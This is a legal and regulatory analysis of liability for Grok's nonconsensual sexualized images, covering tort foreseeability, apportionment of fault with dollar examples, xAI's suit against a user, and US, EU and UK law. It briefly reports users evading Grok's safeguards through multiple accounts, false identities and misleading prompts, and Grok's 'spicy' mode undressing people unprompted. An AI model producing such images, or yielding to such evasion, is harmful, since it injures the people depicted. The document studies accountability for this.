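When an image generator posts directly to a social platform, abuse is public, so the platform operator can see it in its own feed as it happens. A developer whose product makes pictures privately has to check its logs to see abuse. xAI could also change Grok on any day, so what it should have foreseen depends on when Grok made the picture.

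| When Grok made the picture | What xAI had reason to know | Strength of a superseding-cause defense |
|---|---|---|
| **Before May 2025** | People used nudifier apps to make such pictures | Arguable |
| **May to December 23, 2025** | Maiberg had reported the same abuse in Grok's replies | Weak |
| **December 24 to 30** | The same, and xAI had opened editing to everyone | Weak, though the scale was harder to predict |
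| **December 31 to January 14, 2026** | The abuse was all over X | Almost none |
| **After January 14** | The abuse was notorious, but xAI had added safeguards | Depends on how the user got through |

Fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America gave another warning on August 15, 2025, when they asked regulators to investigate Grok Imagine. Winters (2026) recalls the request in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, a letter to the same regulators dated January 5. This is weaker evidence than Maiberg's report because the groups wrote to regulators, not to xAI, and they wrote about the standalone app, which Winters says made it harder at the time to use photographs of real people.

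Marketing also bears on foreseeability. According to the Washington State Attorney General, the attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January noted that it had advertised Grok's permissiveness as a selling point. A company that attracts customers by offering what its rivals refuse can expect some of them to take up the offer. The officials' requests included both fixing Grok and acting against the people who had made the images, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026).

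xAI could win in the situation described in the last row of the table. If it built good filters after January 14 and a user defeated them with a method nobody had seen before, a jury might find the result unforeseeable. Ordinary rewording wouldn't count as a new method, since users had been doing that for months. These differences could also complicate the San José class action, because people depicted in different weeks would face defenses of different strength.

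### Could xAI blame Grok?

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm also may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with that argument. As an example of an attempt, it cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a bereavement fare. The airline told the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about $812.

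The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Lawmakers amended the bill in September 2025, so defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow.

The amendment doesn't affect the circumvention defense, because xAI blames people rather than Grok. It matters when Grok adds something nobody requested. If a user asked for an ordinary video and "spicy" mode undressed the woman in it, xAI couldn't tell a California jury that the model had done this by itself, but it could still argue that it could not have foreseen the result.

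xAI could also argue that the ban doesn't cover pictures from December, because California courts generally presume that a new statute doesn't apply to earlier events. A Texas court that applied Texas law to the claim would probably not apply the ban at all.

### Who pays when several parties are at fault

If the requester's crime doesn't relieve the companies of liability, a jury normally assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them, and a party that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the rest. Under several liability, each party owes only its own percentage, so the victim bears the loss if one can't pay.

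Most states now combine joint liability with liability limited to each defendant's share. In California, voters changed the rule in 1986 so that defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as missed wages and therapy, but each owes only its own percentage of the award for distress, humiliation and damaged reputation. That is bad for people depicted in Grok's images, since most of their losses are of the second type.

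Jurors tend to put most of the blame on the person who intended the harm, which reduces what a careless company owes, even if its carelessness was failing to stop that person. California allows this reduction. In a 1991 case about an assault outside a bar, the jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the bar, so the bar owed only 20% of the damages for pain and distress.

Tennessee's Supreme Court took the opposite view in 1997, in a case about a psychiatric patient who beat a nurse. It held that jurors should not compare a doctor's negligence with the attack the doctor should have guarded against. The state's legislature has since restricted joint liability, so the ruling may count for less now. The American Law Institute took the same position as the court in its 2000 Restatement, which says that someone who fails to protect a person from a specific risk of deliberate harm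 also owes the attacker's share of the damages. Under that rule, blaming the user would not reduce what the companies owe.

In California, the requester can't use these rules to reduce what he owes by blaming xAI, and he has no right to contribution from xAI.

### A worked example

Suppose a picture costs a woman $20,000 in lost pay and therapy, and a jury awards her another $80,000 for distress and damage to her reputation. She sues the requester, the developer and the platform operator. All three are liable, but the requester has no money. The table shows what she would collect from the two companies under two divisions of fault. The last column treats the companies in the second division as one defendant with 60% of the fault.

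| Rule | Requester 60%, developer 30%, operator 10% | Requester 40%, developer 45%, operator 15% | Requester 40%, one combined company 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | $52,000 | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| **New York** | $52,000 | $68,000 | $100,000 |
| **South Carolina and Texas** | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| **The Restatement's rule** | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

In California's first cell, the companies owe all of the $20,000 and 40% of the $80,000. In South Carolina and Texas, a defendant with a minority of the fault owes only its own percentage of the whole award, but one with most of the fault is liable for all of it. New York applies a similar threshold only to the $80,000.

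The exceptions to these limits could matter more than the percentages. In New York and South Carolina, a defendant that acted recklessly can owe the full amount. The woman could reasonably argue that publishing these pictures for two weeks, in full view of the platform's users, was reckless.

States also differ on what happens when nobody can find the requester. In New York, if the woman shows that she could not bring him into the case despite a diligent effort, the court leaves out his share of the fault. In the first column, the developer would then have three-quarters of the remaining fault and would owe the entire $100,000. Texas lets a defendant assign fault to an unknown criminal, so she could lose $60,000 there if the requester's account is anonymous.

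### One owner, or a stranger's app in between

If Grok's developer and X's operator were unrelated companies, each would blame the other, and the woman would need to sue both. Because they have the same owner, blaming each other only shifts the loss within the corporate group. xAI can hardly tell a jury that X Corp., its own subsidiary at the time, was the reckless one.

Keeping the companies separate can still save the group money. In the table, a developer with 45% of the fault and an operator with 15% each stay below the threshold, while a single company with 60% would owe everything. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2008 that companies don't share liability merely because they operate as a single business. A plaintiff could avoid this problem by proving that xAI designed the whole link, which would put most of the fault on xAI.

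Suing xAI alone, as both groups in San José did, carries a smaller risk. Under California's ordinary rule, a jury could assign 10% of the fault to the absent X Corp., and in the first column the woman would collect $44,000 instead of $52,000. If she wins on strict liability, xAI would owe X Corp.'s share too, because California courts don't divide responsibility among the companies that supplied the same defective product.

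That rule matters more when a licensee's app sits between the model and the user, because the app company may be abroad, where an American judgment can be hard to collect. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the requester, 30% to the app company and 20% to the developer, and only the developer can pay. On the same losses, a California victim who proved only negligence would collect $36,000, or $60,000 if the developer and the app company counted as suppliers of one defective product. To recover the larger amount, she would have to satisfy the component-parts rule, under which a company is not liable merely for supplying a sound part.

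An app company can also be a superseding cause, for example if it secretly removed a developer's filters. The argument is weaker for a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because it can inspect the requests and cut the customer off. Stability AI couldn't do either once people had downloaded its models. But if it trained those models on abuse material, as Lieff Cabraser alleges, its mistake came before any app company's.

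### xAI's lawsuit against a user

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reports that xAI accuses him of uploading ordinary photographs of adults and children and trying to get Grok to make explicit pictures from them. xAI says he broke its terms of service. It is seeking damages, a permanent order barring him from Grok, and reimbursement if his alleged victims sue the company.

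Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes xAI's suit against Harwood as apparently the first in which an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. Microsoft sued a group in 2024 for misusing an image generator, but Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) notes that those defendants had allegedly stolen access to the generator. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything.

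xAI's complaint presents the circumvention defense in its strongest form. According to CNN, xAI alleges that Harwood created multiple accounts and wrote "misleading prompts". Deepfake Watch (2026) adds that he allegedly used false identities, and that xAI stresses how often its safeguards refused him. Those refusals could also count against xAI. If Grok kept refusing the same man, xAI had a record of someone repeatedly asking for child abuse material, and plaintiffs will ask why it let him keep trying.

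xAI also cites its enforcement record for 2026: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation, and at least 244 arrests. Those are large numbers, but the quality of the reports is in dispute. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, cites the clearinghouse's complaint that more than 90% of xAI's reports lacked the information needed to act on them. In the case of the stepfather who allegedly made thousands of images, the plaintiffs say that xAI sent only the original photograph and ignored a police request for the generated pictures and the internet address behind them.

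Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* criticizes the suit, even though its author has long argued that users, not platforms, should answer for what they do online. The article calls it "very wrong" for xAI to ask one user to bear the cost while leaving its own promotion of the tool out of the complaint. It describes Harwood's alleged conduct as monstrous but adds that Musk had laughed about a milder version of it.

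The request for reimbursement relies on an indemnity clause, a contract term under which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. Grok's users agree to cover claims related to their use of the service and its output. Texas courts read such clauses strictly, and any requirement that someone else pay for a company's own negligence must be express and conspicuous. The passage Techdirt quotes doesn't mention xAI's negligence. Notice could also be a problem, since Judge Freeman has found that Grok doesn't make its terms conspicuous enough, though her ruling doesn't bind a Texas court.

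Even a clear victory might be worth little to xAI. Techdirt found no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so there may be no loss to reimburse, and Harwood could not cover a large judgment on his own. The clause also binds only xAI and its users, so a woman whose picture Harwood altered could still collect from xAI whatever a court decided it owed her.

The case went to Judge O'Connor, who in February had dismissed the claims against X over the copied OnlyFans videos. No ruling was known by early December. If Harwood doesn't respond, xAI could win by default without anyone arguing the other side of the indemnity question.

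## What do statutes and regulators require of the companies?

Courts assign responsibility under tort law case by case, after the harm. Legislators can assign it in advance by setting duties, with penalties, for people who request images, developers and platform operators. Their rules differ in whether they apply to making an image, publishing it, or connecting an image generator to a platform.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Maximum penalty | Making or publishing? |
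|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime (US)** | Anyone | Knowingly publishing an intimate picture without consent | Two years in prison, or three if it shows a minor | Publishing |
| **TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal (US)** | Platforms that host users' posts | A valid request | Civil penalties, about $53,000 per violation in 2025 | Publishing |
| **DEFIANCE Act (US bill)** | People who knowingly make, share or solicit sexually explicit fakes | Lack of consent | Damages of $150,000 to $250,000 | Both |
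| **Minnesota's nudification law** | Companies that offer the tools | Letting people use them | Civil penalties, up to $500,000 per violation in an early version of the bill | Making |
| **Digital Services Act (EU)** | Very large platforms, including X | Every year, and before important new features | 6% of worldwide turnover | Publishing, and the link to a model |
| **AI Act ban (EU)** | Mainly developers | Offering a system without adequate safeguards | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Making |
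| **Online Safety Act (UK)** | Platforms | Risk of illegal content, and significant changes to the service | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Publishing, and the link to a model |

### Crimes and removal in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person online without their consent, including an AI-generated picture that looks real. Baldocchi notes that the Act gives the depicted person no right to damages.

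The crime is hard to apply to Grok's replies, because the requester only asked for a picture and the companies' account posted it. A prosecutor could argue that the requester caused the publication, since federal law punishes people who willfully cause a crime. Companies can commit federal crimes, but it would be hard to prove that xAI "knowingly" published a picture that none of its staff had seen.

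The definition of an intimate picture also leaves out much of what Grok posted. It covers exposed genitals and nipples, sexual acts and sexual fluids, so it would include some of the worst January pictures but not an ordinary bikini edit.

Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers deepfakes and copies, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The FTC enforces it as a rule against unfair or deceptive practices. It invites people to report platforms that miss the deadline in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In May the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites. There are no reports of a penalty against X.

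The removal duty doesn't depend on who made the picture, so X should have to delete Grok's posts as well as users' uploads. The duty probably doesn't apply to the standalone Grok app, because the Act mainly covers services that exist to host users' content.

The South Carolina woman's picture stayed up for three days, so the 48-hour removal rule would have taken it down at most one day sooner, even if she had reported it the moment it appeared. If it showed her only in a bikini, the rule wouldn't have helped at all. At its January peak, Grok would have posted about 400,000 more sexualized images of women in the 48 hours X had to act on one request. A new edit of the same photograph doesn't count as a copy, so she would have had to find and report it separately.

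Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), as summarized by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new American regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people generate sexual fakes of real people. Fontana and colleagues don't name the regulation, but it is probably the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

That result is discouraging, but it may not apply to X. A small forum can ignore American regulators, and its members can move elsewhere. X is a large company with assets to lose, and it acted quickly on the copyright complaints in Li and colleagues' audit. The forum study also doesn't show whether the law deterred people less committed to making such pictures.

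### Bills and state laws

The DEFIANCE Act would give depicted people the right to sue that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. According to Baldocchi, it would apply to people who knowingly "produce, distribute, solicit and receive" sexually explicit fakes. Because it covers people who "solicit" fakes, a requester could be liable even though Grok made and posted the picture. xAI would be harder to sue, since the plaintiff would again have to prove knowledge.

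The Senate passed the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, but there are no reports of a House vote. The Senate had also passed a version in 2024 that the House never took up. If the House doesn't act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

Minnesota law bars companies from letting people use a service to nudify pictures of identifiable people, so a company can break the law even if nobody publishes the result. xAI's First Amendment challenge to the law is still undecided. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks society should shun nudification apps and their users, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and worries that it lets Musk present himself as a defender of free speech.

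Other states have relied on general powers. Besides the Virginia and Oregon suits, California's attorney general opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January, Baldocchi writes. Ignoring such a letter carries no penalty until the state goes to court.

### Europe's duty to assess risk first

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the serious risks that their services create every year. Seck and Maier (2026), policy specialists at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, explain in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that platforms must also do this before they introduce new features. The DSA limits this requirement to features likely to have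 a critical impact on the risks.

Suppose two platforms use the same image model, but one shows each picture only to the requester and the other publishes it automatically. Both fully meet a removal duty if they delete every reported picture on time, even though many more people see the pictures that are published automatically.

The duty to assess risk treats a company that publishes pictures automatically differently from one that leaves posting to the user. Before launch, the company that publishes automatically has to consider what people will ask for, whom the pictures will show and who will see them. It then has to reduce the risks it finds. The DSA lists changes to a service's design among the possible measures, and adding a separate posting step would be one. The company can therefore break the law on the day it connects the model to the feed, before anyone has made a harmful picture.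 No depicted person has to complain, and the regulator doesn't have to show that any particular picture was illegal.

Seck and Maier think it "more than likely" that X did no good-faith assessment before it expanded image editing in December. They infer this from the flood of pictures that followed, which isn't conclusive, because a careful assessment can be wrong. Vergnolle (2026) provides better evidence in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

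One possible answer from X is that Grok belongs to a different service, which X didn't have to assess. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and the DSA covers both. Her conclusion is strongest for Grok's public replies, which exist only on X, and weaker for the standalone app.

X could also argue that no single change was important enough to require a new assessment, since the tagged replies, the edits and the button arrived over many months. If the Commission accepted that, a company could avoid the duty by building a dangerous feature in small steps. Even so, X should have identified the risk of the combined features in its yearly assessment, especially after Maiberg's report in May 2025.

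### Where the DSA case stands

The European Commission opened its investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, and Vergnolle was still treating it as open on December 3. There are no reports of preliminary findings, in which the Commission sets out the breaches it suspects. After preliminary findings, the company can examine the file and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). For X, the maximum fine could depend on whether the Commission counts the revenue of SpaceX, which has owned X since February.

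Eleven months is not unusually slow for the Commission. It opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and published its findings on scam advertisements only this December. It accuses Meta of failing to learn from experience, because a known risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. X might face a similar complaint.

The Commission has also shown that it will treat a design feature as a breach. In November it issued preliminary findings about the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok allegedly failed to assess how the design of its feed could create or worsen risks to users. The concern is repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness and body image, so the Commission's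 case doesn't depend on any one video being illegal. A case about Grok could be simpler, since some of its pictures were plainly illegal.

The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for other conduct, including its blue checkmarks. The fine followed a two-year investigation and was the first under the DSA's content rules. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A decision on Grok would probably lead to a similar court challenge.

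A fine wouldn't go to the people in the pictures. The DSA lets recipients of a service seek compensation for losses that a breach caused them. A woman who posted her photograph on X is a recipient, but someone who never used X might not be. European data-protection authorities are also investigating, and the rules they enforce protect anyone whose photograph a company processes, even without an account.

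### The EU ban on nudification tools

The DSA doesn't apply to a nudifier app that has no platform attached. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly fills that gap by adding two prohibitions to the AI Act, one on realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people made without their explicit consent and one on child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both took effect on December 2.

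A developer breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material. It also breaks it if three things are true of a system built for other purposes:

1. The system's design or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get it without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

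This is close to an American design-defect claim, since both consider foreseeable misuse and available safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists safeguards much like those in Berger Montague's complaint, including cleaned training data, prompt filters and checks on finished pictures. But a regulator can act without an injured plaintiff and doesn't have to decide whether Grok is a product. A breach of the regulation could also help private claimants, because Europe's new product liability rules presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules.

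Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. For a general system like Grok, it is closer to a duty to build good filters. Seck and Maier had warned in March that no safeguard stops every such picture and that the drafts left unclear how good the safeguards had to be. The final preamble calls for state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably prevent such pictures or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but it gives no numerical threshold. If Grok refused nine requests in ten and a user could try again, regulators would have to decide whether the picture from the tenth request was reproducible.

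The ban has a bigger gap for the kind of pictures Grok posted in January. It applies only when a picture shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble expressly excludes partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts. Before the law passed, Seck and Maier pointed out that many of Grok's bikini pictures might therefore fall outside it.

The ban also does not depend on publication. A private app with poor filters would break it just as Grok on X would, and a company with good filters complies even if it posts every picture automatically. A bikini picture that Grok posts beneath a woman's own photograph may therefore be lawful under the ban, but the feature that posted it could still breach the DSA.

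The ban doesn't cover most requesters either. It applies to people who use a system to make the forbidden material, but the AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law has to cover them instead, and by 2027 EU countries must make it a crime to produce or alter intimate material depicting someone and then make it accessible to the public without that person's consent. When Grok posts the picture, a court will have to decide whether the person who tagged it made the picture accessible.

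For AI built into a very large platform, the Commission enforces the ban, and the preamble makes the DSA's risk assessment the "first point of entry". Regulators examining Grok on X should therefore start with that assessment, which X apparently never made. Under the preamble, however, the Commission may use information from a DSA procedure in a procedure under the ban, or the reverse, only if the company agrees, which could slow a second case.

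xAI can't rely on having launched Grok before the ban. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that prohibited practices had to end by December 2. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with turnover above €500 million. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* adds that one national regulator didn't yet know how countries and the EU's AI Office would divide the work.

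A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to test enforcement, but the operators of those nine sites had not withdrawn on their own. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi accepts that the harm is real but says that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for adding prohibitions. It also notes that companies can still export systems banned inside the EU.

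### The United Kingdom

British law comes closest to covering each step separately. Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent has been a crime in England and Wales since February 2026. Someone who tags Grok to request such an image can therefore commit a crime regardless of who posts it.

The Online Safety Act requires platforms to carry out a new risk assessment before "any significant change" to a service's design, a lower threshold than the DSA's. X would struggle to argue that putting an editing button on everyone's photographs was not a significant change. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January that includes this duty. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) attributes the investigation to widespread reports of sexualized deepfakes of adults and minors. Ofcom (2026)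 published an update in October, but no final decision had been reported by early December.

Ofcom's powers don't extend to the model itself. In February it said it couldn't investigate how the standalone Grok app creates images, because of the way the Act treats chatbots. Its newer measures also concern distribution. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce protections against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

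Ofcom also can't act quickly. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, its head of online safety explains that it can ask a court to cut off a service's income or block the service in the UK (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom normally has to show that the breach is continuing, and an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. The worst of the January surge lasted about two weeks, and xAI had restricted Grok's account before any such case could have finished. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order temporary changes in urgent cases. The European Commission already has a similar power under the DSA, but there are no reports that it has used that power against Grok.
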